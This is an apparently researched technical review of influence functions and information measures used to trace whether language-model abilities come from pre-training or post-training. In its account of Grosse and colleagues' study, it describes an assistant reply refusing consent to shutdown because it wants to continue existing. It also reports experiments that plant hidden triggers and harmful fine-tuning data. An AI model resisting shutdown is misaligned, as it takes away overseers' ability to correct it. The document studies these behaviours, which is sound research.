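θ − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The gradient of the example's loss determines which way the example pushes the weights. Multiplying by the inverse curvature matrix converts this push into a change in the weights. The change is large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply, because moving the weights there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

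Researchers usually care about an output, such as the log-probability of an answer, and not about the weights themselves. If f is that output, multiplying by its gradient gives

change in f ≈ −ε ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Adding a second copy of the example corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing it to ε = −1/N.

In the simplest case, the model has one weight, θ. If it learns the mean of 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10 by minimizing the average of ½(x − θ)², it predicts 5. The gradient of the loss on the example 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, and the curvature is 1. Removing the 10 means setting ε to −1/5, so the weight should change by −(−1/5) × 1 × (−5) = −1, which moves the prediction to 4. Retraining on the other four numbers gives 3.75.

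The formula underestimates the movement because it uses the curvature from before the 10 was removed. The remaining examples have only four-fifths of the original total weight, so the curvature is four-fifths as large and the true movement is −1/0.8 = −1.25. Predicting the change in an output f adds a second error, because the formula treats a curve as a straight line. If f is −½(7 − θ)², a measure of how well the model predicts a new value of 7, its gradient is 2 and the predicted change is −2, but the actual change is about −3.3. Both errors are almost zero when one example among millions changes weight, but the formula has worse problems in large networks.

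### Making the calculation possible for large models

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Neural networks usually have many equally good settings of their weights, and developers stop training before reaching any of them, so the curvature matrix may have no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) follows earlier work in replacing it with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and in adding a small positive number, called damping, to the curvature in every direction.

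With these repairs, the formula estimates how the finished model would respond to a nudge on one example while staying close to its present weights and outputs, rather than what would happen if the model were trained again without that example. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect it to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit (a group of internal parts that together perform a computation). This is a serious limitation here because forming a new circuit is one way a model could acquire a skill.

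The other obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix, which has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights. A method called K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's matrix using two smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices together have about 34 million. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) takes the main directions from the smaller matrices and measures the curvature along each one from data.

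*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the EK-FAC shortcut on a tiny model with about 1.6 million weights. It compares the shortcut's rankings of training examples with those from a slow iterative calculation. The rank correlation was 0.61 for EK-FAC and 0.22 for a method that ignores curvature and only multiplies the two gradients. After about 70 minutes of preparation, EK-FAC scored 500 examples in under four seconds, while the slow method took 15 minutes. The comparison shows that EK-FAC approximates the formula fairly well, but not that the formula predicts the result of retraining.

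Gradient projection saves memory by compressing each gradient, which has as many entries as the model has weights, into a much shorter list of random combinations of those entries. Dot products between gradients stay approximately the same, and the curvature matrix for the short lists is small enough to invert. TRAK, a widely used attribution method, works this way. If the lists are too short, the error from compression can be as large as the signal. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, calculates that 128 entries would add an error of about 0.09 to the similarity between two gradients, which is about the size of the signal in that study. The study used 65,536 entries instead. An earlier version of its code had kept only the gradient entries for the first 65,536 weights instead of combining all of them. Those weights covered only about 43 tokens of the vocabulary, and the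 token under study was not among them.

Even with these shortcuts, ranking all the pre-training data for one question takes about as much computation as pre-training the model. Researchers therefore score a sample of the data, or first select documents that resemble the question.

### Patterns that would point to a source

Finding where an ability came from requires interpreting the list of influential documents. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, which summarizes work by Grosse and colleagues, describes two possibilities. If a model answered by splicing together training passages, the influential passages should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer. If they shared only a theme with it, the model would probably have learned something more abstract. Comparing several questions and including the post-training data allows more predictions.

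| Source of the answer | Most influential examples | Pattern across similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Documents that contain the answer or nearly the same text | Each question has its own influential documents |
| A general procedure | Documents that explain the method or apply it to other cases | Many documents influence all the questions in a similar way |
| Post-training | Post-training examples of the behaviour, without matching pre-training documents | The same post-training examples influence all the questions |

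The last row requires scores for both stages of training, which most studies do not calculate. It is also the hardest to establish, because searching a small sample of pre-training data can easily miss a matching document.

### What influences facts and reasoning

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way had 300 million. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an assistant declined to consent to being shut down, saying that it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene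 from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks the crew to stay.

Influence also became more abstract in larger models for mathematics and programming. When the researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, the influential English passages affected the translated versions too, and much more strongly in larger models. A small fraction of the examples accounted for most of the influence, but no single passage had enough to suggest that the model was reciting it. A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply, and reversing the order reduced its influence almost to zero.

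Grosse and colleagues ran these calculations on pre-trained models, even though the shutdown reply came from a fine-tuned assistant. They could therefore identify pre-training passages that made the reply more likely, but could not measure how much fine-tuning had contributed. The models are also old and small by current standards, and the search covered only part of the pre-training data.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to compare reasoning with recall. The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored five million pre-training documents containing about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, slopes or linear equations,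 and the researchers chose types that the model could solve at least 80% of the time.

A document's influence on one reasoning question usually predicted its influence on others of the same type. The correlation was strongest for questions about slopes. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did most control questions, which looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Similar wording therefore cannot explain the whole result, although some of the correlation seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps.

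| Finding among the most influential documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500, so the low figures for reasoning are not entirely due to answers missing from the sample. The influential documents often demonstrated the method instead. One, for example, contained a short JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line.

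This is good evidence that the models had learned a procedure rather than looking up answers. However, if reasoning draws on a broad set of documents, influence should be spread more evenly across documents for reasoning questions than for factual ones, and for the larger model it was slightly more concentrated. Ruis and colleagues suspect that noise may be responsible, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question. They also accept that the models might have relied on rare documents that their sample missed, although they consider this unlikely for sums with small numbers.

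### Testing the scores against known sources

A plausible list of documents does not prove that the method works, because a keyword search would also find pages about slopes. Stronger tests use data whose effects researchers already know. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on mixtures of harmless examples and 20 harmful ones. Llama answered 0.5% of harmful requests after training on harmless examples alone and 90% after training on a mixture, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible.

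Influence methods ranked a harmful training example first for 92.5–95% of Llama's harmful answers when such examples made up half of the data, but for only 0.1–7.3%, worse than chance, when they made up 8%. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the answer and of each training example, succeeded 97.7% of the time. It also did better than the influence methods at finding examples of the same emotion or grammatical task, and examples used to plant a hidden trigger.

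Li and colleagues give three explanations. The first is approximation error. With damping, the inverse curvature matrix can become almost the same in every direction, so the formula reduces to multiplying two gradients. The second is uncertain convergence, because the gradients remain unstable during fine-tuning and it is unclear which version of the model to use. The third is that changes in the weights may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful examples and on harmless ones moved Llama's weights by the same distance, 0.13, but changed its rate of harmful answers by 90.7 and 0.24 percentage points, respectively.

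The last argument is weaker than it looks because the formula multiplies the weights' movement by the gradient of the output, so two movements of equal length can have very different predicted effects. Li and colleagues also did not test EK-FAC. Still, the failures are a serious warning for anyone using the methods they did test to audit post-training data.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and varying one property of the data at a time. With one document per fact, TRAK recovered about 90% of the correct documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered less than 10%, while EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's recall almost to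 zero.

Only a few tokens in each document stated the fact, and averaging over the whole document diluted their influence. The usual loss made this worse. If p is the probability the model gives to a token, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)].

The factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. A fact the model has learned thoroughly therefore adds very little to the score of the document it came from. Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one based on log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring tokens. Average recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

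They also tested the new loss on a separate set of real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. Removing the documents ranked highest by ordinary TRAK reduced accuracy by 8%, compared with 40% for the log-odds version. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Retraining provides much better evidence than a list of relevant-looking documents because it tests the counterfactual that influence functions are supposed to estimate.

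In this study, the internal-representation method that did so well for Li and colleagues was weak in every setting, while keyword search was strong because the invented names were so distinctive. A method's success on one dataset is therefore poor evidence that it will work on another.

### Influential examples without the property

Fine-tuning tests add small datasets to a trained model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) instead controlled pre-training itself. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, and trained again. The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts. For each test item that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, they checked whether the ten most influential sentences had the property.

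On average, the methods favoured sentences with the right property, but the results varied widely. The best method reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 51% for two other grammatical patterns, and 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself". For facts, it reached 35% with one training corpus and 26% with the other. Keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, mainly because the same few words recur. The influence rankings also benefited from comparing each correct sentence with a matching incorrect one, which is unavailable in ordinary use.

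Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to match "boy" with "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia-trained model, only 19% of the influential sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one.

These sentences may be mistakes or real indirect evidence, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two. The retraining results suggest that indirect evidence matters. The full Wikipedia model answered correctly on about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. Retraining without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, and without many that mentioned only one, eliminated only 261 of these correct answers. Some of the rest probably survived because the filter missed other names for the same thing, or because the model guessed well among the options. Still,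 the lack of a direct statement in the training data does not prove that a model could not have predicted the fact.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting examples

Deleting influential post-training examples should weaken the behaviour they support, and giving them more weight should strengthen it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four open models with one to seven billion parameters. They ranked the models' SFT examples by their influence on declining to answer unanswerable questions, chose 2.5% from each end of the ranking, and retrained each model with the same data order.

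Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked much better. When the researchers kept the questions but replaced the responses with refusals, the models declined more often, and the opposite rewriting made them decline less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

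They repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. In the table, higher scores mean safer behaviour, and "influential" examples are those that should have supported refusal.

| Change to the SFT data | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Influential examples given double weight | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Influential examples deleted | 0.784 | 0.825 |
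| Random examples deleted | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Influential examples rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Random examples rewritten to refuse | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Influential examples rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Random examples rewritten to comply | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of supposedly helpful examples slightly reduced safety, and deleting them did less damage than deleting random ones. Rewriting examples had large effects, but on WildJailbreak it hardly mattered which examples the researchers rewrote into compliant ones. Rewriting the influential examples as refusals also made the model reject more harmless requests.

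Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores identify places where new supervision has an unusually large effect. That is useful for changing a model, but it doesn't show where the original behaviour came from, because rewriting teaches the model something that was not in the data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the data that shaped a model most is not necessarily the best data for training it further.

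The weak effect of deletion is more relevant to the source of a behaviour, but it has several possible explanations. The ranking may be wrong, the remaining 97.5% of the examples may teach the same thing, or the base model may already have had the behaviour. Deleting larger groups of similar examples would help distinguish the last two. If the behaviour remained without any relevant post-training examples, it would probably have come from earlier training.

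### Attribution in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples to score for influence, because the model writes its own training data as it learns. Nautiyal created a case with a known cause by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A short round of SFT on ten examples introduced the association, and some of the answers containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus reward during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps. Nautiyal then tested whether attribution methods could find the rewarded answers.

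About 40% of the answers the attribution methods selected had earned the bonus, compared with about 9% for random choice, but no method did much better than chance among the steps where the bonus was active. Across all steps, ranking by gradient size, without any reference to "frobnitz" or "QZXBT", did about as well as the attribution methods, and beat the best one in two of three runs. GRPO learns only when the answers in a group earn different rewards, and the bonus created such differences, so large gradients could identify steps where the model was learning without identifying what it learned.

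Scoring each answer separately did not solve the problem. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked an answer with the behaviour above one without it, after adjusting for the probability the model assigned to each answer. Three runs with identical settings gave 49%, 62% and 63% (chance is 50%). When Nautiyal sampled new answers from the second run's model, the result fell from 62% to 53%. A study that reported only one run could have concluded either that the method beat chance or that it did not.

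The gradient of the trigger token alone gave a more consistent signal, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that averaging over a whole document hides the important tokens. But the behaviour was a single unusual word, and a reasoning strategy spread over hundreds of tokens would be harder to trace.

Retraining gave clearer results. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded answers reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. In the first run, the model still gave the trigger response about 65% of the time after retraining without the rewarded answers, because SFT had already taught it the association. The rewards had strengthened an existing behaviour, so analysing them alone would have missed its origin.

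### Dividing credit between pre-training and post-training

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale whenever researchers trace an ability to post-training data. They measure a post-training example's influence around weights that pre-training has already shaped, so the score depends on what the model learned beforehand. Suppose a model solves no problems of a certain kind after pre-training alone, none after post-training alone, and 60% after both. Removing either stage lowers accuracy by 60 points. The two drops add up to 120 points, twice the accuracy to be explained, and dividing the 60 points between the stages requires a further assumption about how to share them.

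A post-training example can therefore have a high score through either elicitation or acquisition. Olmo 3's base model solved far more problems when its answer began with "Okay". An example that made this opening more likely could strongly influence correct answers even if it contained no mathematics. Because f can be any smooth function of the weights, researchers could calculate the example's influence on the opening and on the rest of the answer separately. Influence mainly on the opening would point to elicitation. Influence on the later steps, given the same opening, would be better evidence that the example had taught part of the solution, although the example might only have made a familiar step more reliable.

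Studies that trace a finished model only to its pre-training data have the reverse problem. Ruis and colleagues took the answers and their gradients from fine-tuned models, but took the document gradients from the base models and left out the fine-tuning data. They justified this partly by citing earlier findings that SFT mainly enhances existing capabilities. That is reasonable for a study of pre-training, but their results cannot be used to test whether SFT adds new capabilities.

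Multi-stage influence functions try to follow a document's effect through both stages. Bao and colleagues assume that fine-tuning minimizes its own loss, L_ft, plus a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights, θ_pt:

L_ft(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ_pt‖².

If a pre-training document shifts θ_pt by a small amount d, the fine-tuned weights, θ_ft, shift by α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹d, where H_ft is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss and I is the identity matrix. With one weight, α = 1 and H_ft = 3, a quarter of the original shift survives. Fine-tuning thus largely overwrites pre-training in directions where its own loss is steep and leaves it intact where that loss is flat. Combining this with the ordinary formula for d gives the score

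∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L_pt(z, θ_pt),

apart from a constant factor of −α. The two inverse matrices carry the document's effect first through pre-training and then through fine-tuning.

Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so Bao and colleagues checked whether the weights stay close anyway. Fine-tuning moved the weights by at most 8% of their original size in one pair of models and by about 1% in the other. This supports the approximation, but it doesn't show that behaviour changed little, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights by equal amounts in Li and colleagues' work.

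Bao and colleagues tested the method on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model whose pre-training data covered most of the test facts. With little damping, the multi-stage score was better than a single-stage score or keyword search at finding sentences that supported the facts. With more damping, it was only slightly better than the single-stage score, and even the best results were far from perfect.

The method also does not determine how much credit for an output belongs to pre-training and how much to fine-tuning. Its scores omit the factor α, so they rank pre-training documents against one another but are not on the same scale as scores for fine-tuning examples. Restoring α would not settle the split, because α comes from an assumption added after training, and changing α changes how much of pre-training's influence appears to survive fine-tuning.

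A case study with another fine-tuned model, dolly-v2-3b, shows that a document can be relevant to an answer without explaining it. Asked where fortune cookies originated, the model answered China. But according to the Wikipedia article ranked most influential, fortune cookies are not a tradition in China, and a very similar cookie was made in Kyoto in the 19th century. Bao and colleagues had searched only documents similar in meaning to the question, so the top result was almost certain to be about fortune cookies, whether or not it had contributed to the answer.

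## Measuring how much information training had to add

Influence scores rank training examples, but they don't measure how much information those examples had to add. A French speaker needs only one instruction to reply in French, while someone who doesn't speak the language needs years of lessons. Fine-tuning should similarly need little information to bring out a skill the model already has, and much more to teach it one it lacks. Researchers have tried to measure this difference by counting bits, examples and changed parameters.

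### Coding labels one at a time

If a model gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code for that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of one half takes one bit, one with 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with one in 1,000 takes about ten bits. Fine-tuning minimizes this quantity as its loss, so a model that predicts labels better can encode them in fewer bits.

Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a base model and the same training program. Alice has a set of labeled questions, and Bob has the same questions without the labels. Alice wants to give Bob her fine-tuned model, but sending its weights could take billions of bits, so she sends the labels instead. She encodes the first label using the base model's predictions, Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it. She encodes the second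 label with the updated model, and they continue this way through the rest. This is called prequential coding, short for predictive sequential coding. Once Bob has all the labels, both can make more passes over the data without Alice sending anything else.

The total cost is the sum of the losses during the first pass, each measured before the model trains on that label. Some of these bits describe details that even the final model cannot predict. Subtracting them gives the excess description length (EDL), the number of bits of generalizable information that the model absorbed:

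EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test.

Here ℓᵢ is the code length of label i, n is the number of labels, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples from the same source.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 labels for different tasks. Both start at a loss of 1 bit per label, as if guessing between two answers, and end at 0.1. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 after two examples, so its labels take 2 × 1 + 998 × 0.1 = 101.8 bits to encode. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 1.8 bits. The second model's loss falls evenly over the 1,000 examples, so its labels take about 550 bits and its EDL is about 450. The second model absorbed about 250 times as much information as the first, even though their starting and final losses were the same.

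EDL also changes with dataset size. The table shows EDL per example for the same two learning curves, assuming each model makes a single pass through the data.

| Training examples | Loss drops after two examples | Loss falls evenly over 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 bits | 0.005 bits |
| 100 | 0.018 bits | 0.045 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0018 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.00018 bits | 0.045 bits |

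Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall from the start in elicitation, because later examples add almost nothing. In teaching, they expect it to rise while the model is still learning the skill, then fall once further examples are redundant.

A low EDL suggests that training elicited an existing skill, but only if performance has also improved a lot. After ten examples, the slow learner's EDL is about 0.05 bits, compared with 1.8 bits for the fast learner, because the slow learner has hardly learned anything yet.

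### Four simple cases

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show what EDL measures, the simplest of which has random labels. With four equally likely labels, each takes two bits to encode. The model can memorize 1,000 of them, but it will still need two bits for each new one, so EDL is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0. If memorizing makes the model overconfident about new labels, EDL can be negative. Measures of storage do count memorized random data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits of random sequences per parameter.

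The zero result depends on the base model already limiting its predictions to the four possible labels. If it gives most of its probability to other words before training, it will absorb some information just by learning the list of labels. Repeating the training with shuffled labels would measure that part of EDL.

A single example can change how a learner answers many questions. Suppose a learner is considering eight equally likely rules, and only one of them answers yes to a particular question. If the answer is yes, the learner's loss is three bits, because it gave that answer a probability of one in eight. The learner then knows the rule and can predict every later answer with no loss, so EDL is three bits however many questions the rule covers. Similarly, a base model might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or with "A simple addition problem", and it could learn from one example which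 kind of answer to give.

Donoway and colleagues overstate this point when they write that a label's mutual information with the rule can far exceed the label's entropy. A yes-or-no label can provide more than one bit only when it is unexpected, whereas mutual information is an average over the possible labels and cannot exceed the label's entropy. In the example, the answer would be no seven times out of eight. A no provides only 0.19 bits, because it rules out just one of the eight rules, so the average is 0.54 bits.

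Learning an output format can inflate EDL. Suppose a model has to write "The answer is" before a number. Encoding the phrase takes 12 bits in each of the first three examples and none afterwards, while the number never becomes easier to predict. EDL is then 36 bits, although the model is no better at arithmetic. Learning the format can also hide the pattern expected from teaching, because EDL per example may fall at first and rise only when the model starts to learn the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens or teaching the format beforehand.

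The last case is a task made up of many separate concepts. Suppose there are K equally common concepts, and the model learns each one the first time it sees an example of it, which saves Δ bits on every later question about that concept. After n examples, the expected EDL is about

KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and a saving of one bit on each, EDL is about 0.5 bits after ten examples, 26 bits after 100 and nearly 100 bits after 1,000. EDL per example rises at first because each newly learned concept helps with only 1% of questions, so its benefit appears only over a larger dataset. It later falls because most examples repeat concepts the model already knows.

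Donoway and colleagues describe the peak as close to full coverage of the concepts, but their formula places it at 1.79 examples per concept. With 100 concepts, the model would have seen about 83 of them after 179 examples, and would need 519 on average to see them all. A fall in EDL per example therefore doesn't mean the model has nothing left to learn.

### Experiments with known prior knowledge

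*Bits That Count*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the predicted patterns in language models of several families and sizes, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of its best performance. Teaching a new skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The paper also reports controlled experiments that link the patterns causally to what a model knew beforehand.

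Donoway and colleagues' theory paper summarizes an experiment in which they first taught a model multiplication written with operators, then measured how much information it needed to learn the target task. The earlier training reduced that amount roughly 10- to 100-fold and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. When they shuffled the labels as a control, EDL fell almost to zero. Their models ranged from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

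This is the best evidence for the measure because the researchers supplied the prior knowledge themselves. It shows that knowing a related skill reduces the information training has to add for a new task. But anyone testing an unfamiliar model has to infer prior knowledge from how little information training added, and that amount can be small for other reasons.

The same experiments measured how much information a small set of trainable parameters can absorb. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights, called an adapter. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01–0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter in elicitation, but only above about one bit per parameter in teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, that is 10,000–100,000 bits in elicitation and more than a million in teaching.

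Such thresholds could help developers decide when an adapter is too small, but they are hard to interpret as limits on storage, because an adapter's storage capacity should not depend on whether the model already knows the skill. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is still an open question.

### Changing very few parameters

Another way to limit what training can add is to limit the number of parameters it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS paper from 2025, measures the result as

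performance gap recovered = (limited training − base model) / (full fine-tuning − base model).

If the base model scores 20%, the fully fine-tuned model 80% and the model with limited training 50%, the limited training has recovered half of the gap.

Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relation between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered, across model families, sizes and kinds of task. A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. Such a small change could hardly contain detailed instructions for a difficult task.

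The share recovered is measured only against the gain from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to present its answers, a hundred parameters may have recovered half of that gain without improving the model's reasoning.

A low parameter count may also mean that the task is easy. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) trained image classifiers by adjusting a limited number of random combinations of their weights. Classifying images into 100 categories (the CIFAR-100 dataset) took more combinations than classifying them into ten (CIFAR-10), although the two networks were almost the same size, so the number needed depends on the task as well as the network. Comparing a pre-trained network with an untrained one of the same size, under the same limit, would show how much pre-training contributed.

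A LoRA adapter can be very small too. A rank-1 adapter changes each weight matrix by the product of one column and one row of numbers, so it can describe a change to all 25 million entries of a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix using 10,000 numbers. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained one for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and recovered 73–90% of a full fine-tune's performance on reasoning benchmarks. The share of the improvement recovered can be much smaller, because the starting model already has some of that performance. If it scored 60% and the full fine-tune 80%, it would have three quarters of the full fine-tune's performance without the adapter.

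### Training on very few examples

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse. Rank-1 adapters, with only 0.03% as many trainable parameters, also worked well on the 32-billion-parameter model. The paper concludes that the largest model's success was not just due to having more trainable parameters, and that larger models may already have some latent reasoning ability.

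The models of different sizes trained on the same 29 solutions, so if those solutions contained everything a model needed to learn to reason, the smaller models should have benefited too. But larger models may also learn more from each example, even when the skill is new to them. Training models of different sizes on an invented skill, such as the string functions used by Yuan and colleagues, would help separate learning speed from prior ability. All three models had already received post-training, so any latent ability may not have come from pre-training.

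The smaller models raise a problem for EDL as well. They became better at predicting the text of held-out solutions, which lowered their loss, but their reasoning did not improve. EDL uses loss, so it would count that improvement as generalizable information. Scoring only the final answers would avoid some of this problem, but it would also omit the intermediate steps, where the model may have learned most.

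Twenty-nine examples can contain a lot of information. If each solution were 5,000 tokens long and the model needed half a bit per token to encode it, all 29 would take 72,500 bits, or about nine kilobytes. Much of this would describe the particular problems and the wording, but a general method could fit in the rest.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from a similar result. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples brought a model's reasoning to the level of OpenAI's o1-preview. According to the paper, the most natural conclusion is that the ability was already in the pre-trained weights, and that pre-training sets the true ceiling on what any later training can achieve. The first claim is plausible for that model and those benchmarks, but the second does not follow, because bringing out one skill with a few examples does not show what longer training can do with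 another. Abdulsalam and colleagues, for instance, observed reward training produce shortcuts that were absent from the pre-training data.

### The shortest program and the smallest adapter

Examples, prompts and parameter changes are hard to compare directly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts them on one scale by treating each as part of a computer program that adapts a given model. If C(T) is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on task T, and C(T | θ) is the length when the program can also use a model's weights θ, then the information the model contains about the task is

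I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ).

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones. Some contained a compressed prompt, others compressed training examples, and others the weights of an adapter. The length of any program that works is an upper limit on C(T | θ). The researchers had no comparable way to estimate C(T), so they could not measure I(T; θ).

Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school arithmetic problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. The researchers took this model from the end of its first stage of pre-training, before the middle stage that deliberately included worked reasoning, so those examples cannot explain the result.

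Further improvement, to 78.4%, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long. Any claim that adaptation took little information should therefore include the score reached, since a few hundred bytes may be enough for most of an improvement but not for the last six points.

For the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the researchers also tried an untrained network. No program they found raised its arithmetic score above 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained network. On an instruction-following test, the untrained network reached 26.6%, compared with 68.5% after pre-training. This suggests that pre-training was essential for the arithmetic, but that part of the instruction-following score required no prior skill.

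Post-training shortened the programs. The pre-trained model needed about five million bits to reach its best arithmetic score, while after post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. The paper interprets this as post-training making existing knowledge easier to reach. But the programs would also become shorter if post-training had taught the skill from scratch, because the model would then need little further help to use it. The post-training data included the training sets for both tests, which the paper acknowledges may explain part of the effect.

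In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compress a trained adapter as far as possible while keeping 90% of its improvement in loss on held-out data. The number of bits needed for each of three datasets varied with the base model, and so did the datasets' ranking. Labelling financial data took the fewest bits on six of the seven models, but mathematics took fewer on Qwen2.5-7B.

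In one of their results, keeping 90% of the gain in mathematics took 0.41 bits per adapter value on Qwen2.5-7B but 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already specialized in mathematics. This contradicts the simple expectation that a model with more relevant knowledge needs less information. However, the two models may have learned different things. A general model may gain mainly from simple changes in approach, while a specialist may have only finer corrections left to learn. The measure gives the information needed to preserve whatever improvement a model made, not the information needed to bring every model to the same level.

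An adapter's size also does not show how much of its content is useful. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics examples with correct final answers but explanations from unrelated problems. Its accuracy on grade-school arithmetic fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. After they compressed the adapter, accuracy rose to 82.9%, higher than before fine-tuning. The full adapter contained more information, but some of it was harmful. The mismatched explanations probably did not teach the model how to solve the problems, so the small final gain may have come from the correct answers or from a better format.

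These methods produce very different totals. An adapter of the kind David and colleagues used on Qwen2.5-7B has about 40 million values, so at 0.41 bits per value it takes more than 16 million bits. The program for Olmo 3 took 4,358 bits. The gap comes partly from the different models and targets and partly from the method, since a prompt can refer to knowledge the model already has, while an adapter has to specify changes throughout the network. Estimates in bits are therefore comparable only if they were made in the same way.

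### Models with hidden skills

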